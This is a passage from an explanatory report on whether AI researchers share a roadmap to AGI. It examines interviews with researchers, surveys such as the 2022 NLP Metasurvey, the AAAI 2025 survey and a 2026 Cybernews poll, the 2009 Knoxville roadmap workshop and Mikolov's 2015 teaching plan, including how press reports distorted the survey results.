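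Duvenaud's stages are in order and connected by an economic mechanism, but he didn't explain how to get the first expensive system, because he didn't say what the massive experiments would investigate. Lack of thought doesn't account for this gap, since he estimated that he had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI and the distant future. The neuroscientist, by contrast, enjoyed the interview partly because such long-term questions don't come up in daily work.

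Another interviewee focused on coherence. GPT-3 had learned from the writing of a huge number of people, and this researcher wondered how a system with so many "personalities" could make and carry out a plan. The researcher suggested some experiments, but Gates didn't ask what they were, which one reader of the transcript later regretted. If anyone had a more detailed idea of how to reach artificial general intelligence, it could easily have gone unrecorded in the same way.

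### Gleave's distinction

None of these interviewees was asked to separate two claims that are easy to confuse: that current techniques are nearly enough for AGI, and that AGI won't require any very deep new idea. Adam Gleave, then a PhD student working on AI safety at Berkeley, had separated them in August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019). His estimates were:

| What AGI would be built from | Probability |
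|---|---|
| Small variants of the techniques of 2019, with more computing power | 10–20% |
| Any method that a typical AI researcher of 2019 could understand without much work, including those small variants | 40–50% |
| Something radically different | about 50% |

To judge whether a method would be understandable, Gleave imagined a PhD thesis describing AGI and asked whether a typical researcher could read it. The thesis might contain completely different algorithms, but no theoretical insight comparable to a new field of mathematics. Subtracting the narrow estimate from the broad one leaves very roughly 20–40% for methods that are new but not especially hard to grasp.

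Someone who says that researchers basically know how to build AGI could mean that small variants of current methods are enough, or that AGI needs a new method that today's researchers could understand. If small variants are enough, a laboratory can write down most of the route today, much as chipmakers scheduled improvements to a technology they already had. If AGI needs a new method, researchers may be able to say what is missing and recognise the answer when someone finds it, but they can't predict when that will happen. Gleave suggested that a researcher in the 1970s could have followed a thesis on today's neural networks, but that doesn't mean researchers then had a roadmap to building them.

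Gleave leaned against the small variants because of several problems that he thought would each take a lot of research. AI systems still handled memory poorly, struggled to apply what they had learned on one task to another, and needed far more examples than people do. Robots trained in simulation barely coped with the real world. He couldn't imagine one simple trick that would fix everything, though he found it "somewhat plausible" that the same algorithms would do much better with 10,000 times the computing power. His list has little in common with the neuroscientist's except a concern with acting in the physical world. Two sceptics about current methods can thus have quite different research programmes in mind, though two people are too few to establish a disagreement in the field.

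He still said current techniques were probably the best of the known options, though he thought they were reasonably unlikely to succeed. A new theory is hard to produce on demand, so a laboratory might sensibly spend money on scaling even if it doubted that scaling would be enough. Heavy investment in scaling is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory believes it has a complete route to AGI.

### What interviews add, and how they can mislead

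*Big Picture AI Safety*, a later set of 17 interviews with safety experts, was partly meant to capture ideas too vague or intuitive for a survey. In Gleave's interview, for example, one of the interviewers, Robert Long, lost track of which probability belonged to which definition and asked him to go over them again. A respondent who misread the same distinction on a form would have ticked the wrong box. People also volunteer reasons to discount their own answers. The neuroscientist admitted to being sceptical of scaling partly because it wasn't the kind of work they wanted to do.

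The drawback of interviews is that the interviewer influences the answers. Gates waited until after the main questions to tell the neuroscientist about belonging to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. But Gates's opening speech had already mentioned quantum computing as a possible hardware improvement, and moments later the neuroscientist gave it as an example of the advances AGI would need, crediting Gates with the idea. Someone who read only a summary of the answer might think quantum computing was part of the neuroscientist's own view of how to reach AGI.

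Gates also argued back, for example suggesting that companies such as OpenAI would keep making surprising progress without understanding their systems. The neuroscientist agreed that this was possible. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes, so some of the opinions in the transcripts may have formed during the interviews. The share is probably lower for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Still, when Gates contacted interviewees again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

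The percentages also depend on judgement. After the interviews, one assistant did most of the tagging of transcripts for common answers, and Gates made occasional corrections without checking every tag. The tagging wasn't blind, and the analysts call it somewhat haphazard. Gates also varied the questions from person to person. The 75% who expected AGI therefore includes anyone who at any point said something the tagger took as a yes, which is a looser standard than having respondents tick a box. Missing remarks are even harder to interpret, because a researcher who mentioned no steps towards AGI may have had none in mind, or Gates may not have asked.

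### Views from before ChatGPT

The interviews, and the follow-up some months later, took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the interviewees whose listed research interests included natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, predicted AGI within 50 years. This group is too small to prove much, but they worked closest to the technology that soon changed many researchers' expectations.

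Forecasts from that period also underestimated some near-term progress. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, concludes that AI researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic. It gives writing simple Python code as an example from 2022. Gates had asked people to put on a "science fiction forecasting hat" before discussing the distant future. By 2025, the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were debating how soon AI would take over parts of their own jobs.

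Gleave said in 2019 that he would expect AGI sooner if something he thought impossible turned out to be very easy. He had already moved slightly in that direction after OpenAI's system for the video game Dota succeeded with a fairly simple algorithm and a great deal of computing power. Much of the progress since then has also come from scaling, so his 10–20% estimate for small variants looks more dated than the distinction he drew. Still, most respondents to a later survey shared his doubt about current methods.

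## Surveys that asked whether current methods are enough

The researcher Adam Gleave estimated a 10–20% chance that small variants of existing techniques would be enough for AGI. Surveys have since asked larger groups versions of this question. In the best-known result, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. News reports have overstated this finding, and a reader could easily take it to mean that researchers have no idea how to proceed.

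### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), and they reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). In this NLP Community Metasurvey, respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and guessed how many others would agree. One statement was that scaling up established techniques, using the computing power and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had guessed that 47% would.

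The statement is about language technology, not AGI. It is also strong enough that someone who expected scaling to solve most but not all problems in NLP should have disagreed with it. The 17% figure therefore doesn't measure how many researchers thought scaling was useful. The statement's wording is less likely to explain the gap between 17% and 47%, because both figures are about the same statement.

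Many respondents probably judged their colleagues' opinions by the most visible work. Few universities could afford to train the largest models, but everyone in the field read about them, so respondents could easily have mistaken vocal believers in scaling for typical researchers. They also underestimated support for an older idea, that NLP would need explicit linguistic structure. More researchers doubted scaling than the field realised, and some of them had another approach in mind.

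This is a reason to distrust claims based on personal impression that "everyone in the field" knows how to build AGI, or that nobody does. It also weakens the AI Impacts result that 44% of respondents said they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about dates, since those respondents may not have known what the typical researcher thought.

To share a roadmap, researchers need to know what their colleagues would accept. The chip engineers could divide up their work because they had spent three days together finding this out. NLP researchers thought support for scaling was almost three times as high as it was, so they would have had trouble coordinating on a plan that either relied on scaling or rejected it.

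### Who answered the AAAI survey

The 76% comes from *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Francesca Rossi, then its president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, including AGI. AAAI also surveyed its wider community on the same topics and received 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students. 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, while 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

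*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger survey, with 4,260 usable responses. It had a similar balance between universities and companies, with 77% of respondents working in universities or research organisations, but a wider geographical spread, with 25% working in the United States. The researchers ran the survey in the summer of 2024 and found respondents through recent preprints, so they could reach company researchers who don't belong to a scientific society.

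AAAI's 19% includes everyone in corporate research, and most companies that employ AI researchers aren't trying to build AGI. People from IBM, Microsoft, Sony, Google and Nvidia helped write the report, but nobody listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic did. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the frontier laboratories, as the AI Impacts surveys are. Research in the sociology of technology, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, predicts that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. The interviews by Field and colleagues don't fit that prediction well. The AAAI survey can't test it, because it had too few industry respondents and didn't separate the frontier laboratories from other companies.

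### What AAAI asked

Asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In its commentary, AAAI interprets the answers as a sign of doubt about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient. That goes somewhat beyond the question, because someone in the 76% might think that larger versions of today's systems will fail but that a neural network with a better kind of memory would succeed. This person would still believe in machine learning. AAAI did not ask separately about Gleave's middle category, methods that are new but not especially hard to understand.

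Severin Field, who led the 2025 interviews with 25 researchers, also ran a survey that touched on whether existing paradigms can produce AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is mainly about disagreement over the danger of advanced AI. A question about paradigms is broader than AAAI's question about scaling, since researchers can invent a great deal within an existing paradigm. The same person could reasonably answer yes to the question about paradigms and "very unlikely" to the one about scaling.

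Press reports changed the AAAI question in other ways. The Decoder ran the headline "Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI", although its article correctly says the question was about existing AI systems. Those also include methods for robotics, planning and game playing, and combinations of these with language models. Taken literally, the answers express a much wider doubt than the headline suggests. But many respondents probably read the question as being about language models, because companies were spending huge sums to scale them, though there is no way to tell how many did.

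Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 76% of 475 respondents said scaling "will not be sufficient", which is a stronger claim than the "unlikely" they ticked. A respondent who gave scaling a 20% chance of working would have ticked "unlikely" and might still consider it the best option available. Gleave held almost exactly these views in 2019.

### How many people the 76% represents

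Gizmodo's "76% of 475" is also doubtful because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. AAAI gives the share of respondents who answered in several chapters, including the one on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. For two other chapters, the number who answered can be worked out because AAAI printed the results to two decimal places. On AI agents, for example, 29.34% and 68.86% match 49 and 115 people out of 167, and the other percentages for that topic also fit a total of 167 or slightly fewer.

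| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | slightly over 55% | 260 |
| Perception and reality | 36% | 170 |
| AI agents | 35% (calculated) | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% (calculated) | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 |

The reports that quote the 76% don't give the number of people who answered the AGI questions, and the AGI percentages are quoted as whole numbers, which fit too many possible totals for the same calculation to work. If AGI was about as popular as the topics in the table, between 147 and 260 people answered. In that case, between 112 and 200 people doubted that scaling would work, which is 24% to 42% of everyone who took the survey. Most of the others may well have agreed, but the published percentage doesn't show whether they did.

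Self-selection is a bigger problem for this result than the sample size of 150. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a large majority would still be a large majority. But respondents chose first to take the survey and then to answer questions on this topic, and AAAI warns about the second choice in its chapters on hype and on embodied AI. It is hard to guess which way this pushed the result, because questions about AGI could attract people who expect it soon or, equally, people who are tired of hearing about it.

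### What the doubters might want instead

Some respondents who doubted scaling may have had another approach in mind. AAAI didn't ask them about this directly, but its questions on other topics give some idea of the alternatives.

The most discussed candidate is symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, as when a program proves a theorem by applying the laws of logic one at a time. A neural network's knowledge, by contrast, is spread across its weights. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques would be required to reach human-level reasoning. The middle row below comes from subtracting the published figures:

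| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50%, but below 75% | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

The table looks like a three-way split over what kind of system to build. Someone who wants 25% of the system to be symbolic could start with a language model and add a few tools, while someone who wants 75% would presumably start from logic and use neural networks for the parts that logic handles badly. The Decoder instead added the last two rows together and described a "strong consensus" that at least half of the system would have to be symbolic.

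It's also unclear what the percentages measure. They could refer to lines of code, computing time or the importance of the ideas. AAAI mentions that developers already connect language models to calculators, databases and formal reasoning programs. Respondents may have disagreed about whether such a system is 5% symbolic or 50%. The answers are probably best read as a measure of enthusiasm for symbolic methods.

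Self-selection may have inflated that enthusiasm. The questions were part of the reasoning topic, which slightly over 55% of respondents chose, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. People who work on a set of techniques tend to think the techniques are needed. Most of these respondents did not define reasoning strictly, however. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought that it must guarantee correct results, while 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important.

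Many of these researchers, then, favoured a hybrid of language models and symbolic reasoning. This gives them an approach to pursue if scaling fails, but not yet a sequence of steps. The panel's open questions included how best to integrate the two and whether AGI-level reasoning will need breakthroughs beyond both.

Among respondents who answered questions on embodied AI, which studies agents that learn by acting in a physical environment, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Among those who answered on factual accuracy, 73% rated research on new neural-network architectures as important or very important, the highest share for any of the six approaches listed. These views are compatible, but the respondents were volunteers and the groups overlapped. Rating a subject as important for research also does not necessarily mean believing that it leads to AGI.

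The chapter on embodied AI, which the roboticist Alan Mackworth chaired, is fairly optimistic about the existing components. It says researchers have not yet been able to build an agent that matches people across a broad range of physical tasks, but that they "may have some (or most?) of the building blocks", and it finds no intrinsic obstacle. A researcher who agreed with all of this could still have called scaling "very unlikely" to reach AGI, because making the existing parts bigger doesn't assemble them. Yann LeCun, who has his own research programme, would presumably give the same answer for a different reason. AAAI's total would also include anyone who chose that answer because they had no idea what would work, or because they thought AGI was impossible or the term meaningless.

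According to The Decoder, the panel's experts said that current systems lacked long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular past events, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. Gleave's 2019 list also included memory and dealing with the real world. Two lists are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that AI researchers may agree more about what is missing than about how to supply it.

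The survey is better evidence about scaling alone than about other plans. If the people who answered the AGI questions were at all typical, researchers did not share a plan to reach AGI by scaling alone in early 2025, since fewer than a quarter rated its chances of success as better than unlikely. The reasoning questions give some evidence that they had not agreed on a hybrid design instead, because the people most interested in the subject disagreed even about how much of each approach to include.

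### Whether researchers want a route to AGI

Researchers may also lack a roadmap to AGI because they don't want to pursue it. In the AAAI survey, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Taken at face value, most respondents had little reason to plan a route to AGI, so the lack of a public plan would be weak evidence about whether one is possible.

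But the question made respondents choose between two compatible goals. A researcher could want to build AGI and also want its benefits to justify the risks, and might find it awkward to pick the option that didn't mention risk. According to The Decoder, 70% also opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place. The 77% is therefore decent evidence that directly pursuing AGI wasn't most respondents' first priority, but it doesn't do much to show that they would have declined to follow a good plan.

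A roadmap needs a test for each step, but 75% of those who answered on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research. When asked for the biggest difficulty, 40% chose the lack of suitable methods. In the chapter on hype, 61% supported an annual rating of how mature AI technology is at various tasks. A majority also wanted a public, regularly checked collection of predictions about AI's abilities. (AAAI gives the total for this as 59%, but its breakdown into 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed adds up to 69%.) Such ratings and predictions would serve part of the purpose that the table of targets served for chipmakers, and researchers would have had less reason to want them if they already had agreed milestones.

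In the same chapter, 74% of respondents said that hype drives the directions of AI research. Only about 170 people answered, and the topic presumably attracted critics of hype. But if the 74% were even partly right, that is another reason not to infer researchers' beliefs from the large amount of work on scaling. Hype would also help explain why, three years earlier, NLP researchers overestimated how much their colleagues believed in scaling.

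### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The most recent figures come from the online poll that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be.

Compared with AAAI's 76%, this looks like a large shift in favour of current methods. Part of the difference may come from the answer options. A researcher who gave current methods a 30% chance would count as a doubter in the AAAI survey, but could tick "might be sufficient" for Cybernews. The Cybernews question also left out scaling, so respondents could allow for ordinary yearly improvements to a method. The samples differ a good deal too, with 43.7% of the Cybernews respondents in Europe and 21.4% in North America.

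The poll has other weaknesses. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be almost ten percentage points, so it isn't certain that a majority of researchers saw the need for a breakthrough. Respondents needed only to have published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted. Their specialities ranged from AI alignment to planning and autonomous systems, and each had too few respondents to compare it with the others.

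Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only about 20 said that current methods are sufficient to reach it. If AGI exists, current methods produced it, so at least three people must have contradicted themselves or understood one of the questions in an unusual way, and the real number could be much higher.

About 68 of the 103 respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Unless nearly all of them held the contradictory view that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough, some researchers doubted current methods but expected the breakthrough within five years. Like Müller and Bostrom's respondents who expected help from unknown methods, they can't have had a complete roadmap. They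 may have based their forecasts on how quickly researchers had overcome other obstacles.

Only 3.9% thought AGI could never be achieved. So almost everyone who said a breakthrough was necessary also thought someone would make it, or at least didn't rule that out.

### How the meaning of "current methods" changed

It is tempting to line these surveys up and read off a trend:

| Survey | What would have to be enough | Enough for what | Answers |
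|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Scaled-up versions of established techniques | Practically any important problem in NLP | 17% agreed |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Scaled-up versions of current AI approaches | AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Current methods | AGI | 19.4% sufficient, 26.2% possibly, 52.4% breakthrough needed |

The surveys differ in their goals and answer options, and also in the methods respondents would have had in mind, even where the wording is similar. In mid-2022, before ChatGPT, a language researcher asked about established techniques would have thought of models like GPT-3, which mainly continued a piece of text. By the time of the AAAI report, the usual system was also trained on human feedback and could look things up in documents, use tools and work through a problem in steps. AAAI describes all of these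 as existing ways to make language models more reliable, though it notes that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic still got more than half the questions wrong on a test of simple facts. In October 2026, 26.2% of the Cybernews respondents thought AI systems could already help build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. They may have been mistaken, but they clearly had more capable systems in mind than the respondents of 2022.

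The phrase "current methods" comes to include each new invention soon after it succeeds. Suppose a researcher said in 2022 that scaling wouldn't be enough, because models also needed to practise solving problems and learn from which attempts worked. Laboratories then built models that do this. If she says in 2026 that current methods are enough, she hasn't changed her mind, and her doubt in 2022 was correct. But anyone comparing the two surveys would conclude that she now thinks scaling is enough.

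This makes it hard to say whether the AAAI respondents were right. Models that reason at length were new when AAAI published its report, which listed research on them among the ways to make AI reasoning more reliable. A respondent could have counted them as a current approach or as one of the new ideas that AGI would require. If progress since then came from scaling up that kind of training, the doubts of respondents who counted it as a current approach now look weaker, while those who counted it as a new idea can claim they were right.

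Some respondents may also have relied on outdated impressions of AI systems. Henry Kautz, who chaired the AAAI chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception "lags about a year or two behind the technology". If he was right, some of the AAAI respondents were judging the systems of 2023. However, he offered no measurement, and a researcher who knows the latest models well may still have reason to think they will stall.

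Gleave's wording avoids much of this problem because it refers to the techniques and researchers of 2019, so later inventions can't change what his questions mean. Researchers could answer them again every few years, and the answers would be comparable.

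## Attempts to write a shared roadmap: the 2009 workshop and its successors

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draft a common roadmap. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, report that only 13 experts took part, all of whom worked mainly on human-level AI (HLAI). This made the organisers' task easier than uniting the whole field, since the participants already thought the goal was worth pursuing. The organisers hoped to produce a series of milestones along an agreed path, but the group produced milestones without agreeing on a path between them.

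### What the group agreed on

Twelve people wrote up the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They argued that, technical problems aside, the greatest obstacle to AGI was the lack of a common framework for working together and comparing results. They took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, who wrote in 2005 that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted a single system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a separate program for each.

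The group started with a list from two other researchers, John Laird and Robert Wray, and changed it slightly. The list has eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and 12 requirements for the system's design. One requirement is that the system must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would have failed this requirement, because moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken a lot of reprogramming.

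The group also used theories of child development to organise the stages between the roadmap's start and finish. One axis of its map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's theory, which emphasises learning from other people and from cultural tools such as books and calculators. The group listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning, emotion and counting, and suggested tasks to test them. In one task, Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, and the system must say where Sam will think the ball is. The group intended the list to stop researchers from choosing only the tasks that suited their own test environment.

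### What the group left open

The map doesn't set an order for building the competences. Adams and colleagues explain that different schools pursued the same abilities in opposite orders. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) usually wanted perception and movement before language, while researchers who started from logic preferred to begin with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one side, which the group thought would damage cooperation. The group also preferred a map to a competition because the organisers of a competition would have to decide which tasks came first or mattered most.

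Researchers did not agree on an architecture either. Adams and colleagues remark that the field had nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, participants tended to argue for roadmaps that fitted their own research. The disappointed organisers later compared AGI to the peak of a mountain range, which has many ways up and no way to tell from below which is easiest.

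In terms of the four grades of plan, the group had a goal and some tests but no ordered steps. The chip engineers avoided this problem by planning for a single technology. A laboratory director could learn from the 2012 paper what an AGI should eventually be able to do, but not what to fund next.

A second, less visible gap was that a design which meets some of the requirements might not be extendable to meet the rest. Laird and Wray had warned of this problem, but Adams and colleagues left it to individual research projects. They also let researchers temporarily use a simpler program, or even a hidden person, in place of hard parts such as vision. This allowed groups to work in parallel, but it postponed the question of whether the parts would fit together, which a full roadmap would have to answer.

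The group was probably lucky to leave out the order. If it had adopted the one that deep-learning researchers then favoured, the map would have put language after perception and movement, but large language models, which are a product of deep learning, began with language.

### Three of the tests, and where they stand in 2026

The group proposed seven scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with an environment. They covered video games, preschool, reading, understanding stories and scenes, school, making coffee in a stranger's house, and Nilsson's employment test.

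In the video-game scenario, a system gets the picture, the sound and a controller, like a human player, but no access to the game's code. The score serves as its reward and punishment. The games could range from something simpler than *Pong* to *Half-Life*, and would include some that the developers had never seen. Matching human performance at any single game was explicitly not the goal.

Part of this came quickly, in 2015, when researchers published a neural network design that learned a set of classic Atari games from the pixels and the score. But Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) pointed out in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* that it learned each game separately and didn't build on one to learn the next. DeepMind's AlphaStar, announced in 2019, played one game, *StarCraft II*, very well. These results show that a machine can learn to play from the screen or master a hard game,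 but not that one system can pick up unfamiliar games as a person does. Adams and colleagues wanted to measure scores and learning time, but they set no pass mark, so anyone declaring the test passed in 2026 would first have to choose one.

The reading scenario follows the school curriculum, and the system takes the same assessments as children. It starts with picture books, where it must match the characters in the text to the figures in the drawings and infer what someone is doing from a single pose. It then moves on to chapter books. A mature reader is also a critic who looks for misinformation and asks what the author was trying to achieve. Adams and colleagues considered this role new to people working on language understanding.

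By 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice already credited language models with elementary reading comprehension. In 2026, ordinary comprehension is no longer the obstacle, and models can also connect words to pictures. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes an experiment at Stanford and Caltech in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra directed a robot around a kitchen it had never seen. When someone asked for their forgotten medicine, the system searched its stored images of the room and found the right drawer. The task requires matching words to things in pictures, much as a school test would. Models' performance as critics is harder to assess because that part of the test depends on judgement. Language models didn't follow the order of the scenario, since early ones learned from text alone and developers added pictures later.

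The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to knock or ring at the front door, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it, and the householder must have no connection to the team. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice.

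Robots can now do parts of the coffee-making task. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes a demonstration in which Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, filled and tamped the filter, locked it into an espresso machine and served the coffee. The demonstration began at the counter, so it didn't test whether Memo could search an unfamiliar house.

Other robots have worked in unfamiliar homes, but on different chores. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the company Figure says its humanoid tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that had supplied no training data. Figure reports that it completed whole tasks 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a similar model that hadn't first learned from recordings of human behaviour. No independent reviewers had checked these results. The Stanford and Caltech team had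 shown only two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, with long pauses while the model decided what to do. As late as December 2026, DeGeurin called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks that robots were finally figuring out, in *Robots are finally folding towels*.

None of these demonstrations is the complete coffee test. Adams and colleagues thought the main advance would be coordinating all the necessary abilities, and arithmetic supports their view. If the test had ten independent stages and a robot completed each one 90% of the time, it would pass only about 35% of the time.

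They also thought the test would be very hard to cheat on, because building general learning skills was the only economical way to pass it. Some companies are taking a more laborious approach, training robots on recordings of people doing specific tasks. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day operating a robot to pour the same cup of coffee, to produce training data. Sunday Robotics records people doing chores in gloves fitted with sensors. A robot that passes the test because it was trained on enough recordings may be much less general than the 2012 paper assumed. Figure's result suggests that learning from recordings can carry over to new homes, but a robot that can make coffee and beds anywhere may still be unable to learn a job it has no recordings of.

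### Mikolov and colleagues' teaching plan

A single group can put the steps of its roadmap in order without needing rival groups to agree. Mikolov and colleagues, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, did this in 2015, and Richard Sutton and colleagues did it later in the Alberta Plan. Mikolov's group wanted a machine that could learn new concepts through conversation about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. Once it understood addition, for example, it should learn subtraction easily.

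They proposed to teach it in a simulated world that works like an old text-adventure game. The machine, called the Learner, deals with two scripted programs. The Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of plus or minus one, and the Environment responds to commands such as moving, looking and picking things up. The Learner has no eyes or hands, and everything reaches it as a stream of bits. Its education would go roughly like this:

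1. It repeats characters, then words, then longer sequences.
2. It learns to send commands to the Environment. At first the Teacher rewards it for getting the words right, and later only if the command works, so walking into a barrier earns nothing.
3. It learns to generalise. When the Teacher asks for "an object", the Learner has to discover that the Environment accepts only the names of particular things. It may try every name it knows before finding out that looking first is faster.
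4. It learns names for sequences of actions. "Find an apple", for example, means moving and looking repeatedly until an apple appears.
5. It learns to ask the Teacher for directions.
6. It learns to read ordinary text and use the internet, and people take over from the Teacher.

The Learner's score is the number of new tasks it completes in a fixed time. Mikolov and colleagues also proposed a public competition whose final tasks would differ considerably from those used in development. The Teacher might speak a new language, or ask a Learner that had never encountered money to buy and sell things. Memorised answers would be of little use, which makes this a better test of learning than most exams.

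The plan relies on the Learner combining skills it already has, so that later tasks need less coaching. A Learner that can find things, carry them home and count to two should be able to fetch one apple and two bananas without further training. This would require a long-term memory that stores procedures as well as facts. Mikolov and colleagues thought that existing techniques couldn't do this, since even systems with an added memory used it to store data rather than the procedures they had learned.

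They also argued that the machine must be able to represent any algorithm, and guessed that it should add new computing units as it learned. They considered a fixed-size model with immense capacity, but doubted that it would develop a useful internal structure. They had planned the machine's training in detail, but admitted that they had no concrete proposal for building it.

### The path that language models took

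Large language models reached some of the same abilities by a very different path:

| | Mikolov and colleagues' plan | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| First lessons | Simple commands in a scripted world | Predicting words in an enormous body of text |
| Ordinary human writing | Late, after the basic skills | From the start |
| Rewards | From the start | Mostly after the model has learned from text |
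| Examples | As few as possible | A vast number |
| Size | Grows as the machine learns | Usually fixed before training |

The difference is striking because Mikolov had already done influential work on learning from raw text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) describe a way of turning words into lists of numbers, and mention a set they had trained on more than 100 billion words. The 2015 roadmap includes this kind of learning, an early relative of the successful method, but places it near the end, as something the machine could use once it had learned to read.

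Mikolov and colleagues were much more accurate about what the machine would be able to do. They imagined one that would take instructions in everyday language, search the web, find bugs and write programs. In their main example, a man asks it to make sure his elderly mother gets an hour's exercise a day, and it finds her a yoga video and suggests walking to a particular shop. Assistants based on language models can now do much of this.

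They may also have been right about some of the abilities. In 2025 the AAAI panel still listed continual learning and memory of particular events among the things AI systems lacked. Mikolov and colleagues considered a special long-term memory essential to a useful assistant, but useful assistants arrived without it. AGI may need more than an assistant does, though, so a supporter of the roadmap could still argue that language models will stall until someone supplies these abilities.

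Teaching machines in a simulated world has also remained useful, at least in robotics. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a robot system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and that the system then succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors it hadn't seen.

### The 2019 verdict on both roadmaps

Gruetzemacher and Paradice assessed both efforts in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, a paper for the AGI-19 conference. They credited Mikolov and colleagues with the only end-to-end description of how to train an AGI agent, but found it lacked concrete proposals for the harder tasks. They called the 2009 roadmap "a much better guide for AGI progress than forecasts", citing a 2011 expert assessment of when human-level AI would arrive. Their reason was that some of the decade's most impressive advances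 had come in video games and reading, which together covered over half the map.

That argument is weaker than it sounds. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, by the same authors, calculates that advances in video games alone cast doubt on 43.75% of the map as a measure of what remained to be done. Video games take up so much of the map because the 2009 group drew that scenario across every stage of child development. The percentage measures space on a diagram, and according to a footnote, it would be equally extreme to treat it as a realistic indicator of progress or to ignore it entirely. The AGI-19 paper also calls the amount of true progress "debatable".

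The comparison with forecasts is also uneven, because a milestone can be partly met at any time, while nobody in 2019 could check a prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2040. "Guide" could mean that researchers followed the map or only that progress happened to occur in areas it had marked. Gruetzemacher and Paradice support the second meaning, but they give no evidence that the teams behind the Atari, *StarCraft* or language results chose their projects because of the workshop.

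Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted a new workshop that wouldn't depend on a single agreed route. In their method, scenario network mapping, 15 to 20 experts meet for four half-day sessions. One group works forward from current technology while another works backward from several visions of AGI. Participants write each technology on a sticky note, place what it depends on to its left and what it leads to on its right, and connect the notes with ribbon. They then vote on what to keep and add a layer of milestones. A map like this could show rival routes side by side and reveal where they depend on the same unsolved problem. But researchers would still have to decide which route to fund, and the vote might favour the approach with the most supporters in the room. When the paper appeared, Gruetzemacher and Paradice had held only one trial workshop, with early-career researchers.

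### Why tests were easier to agree on than methods

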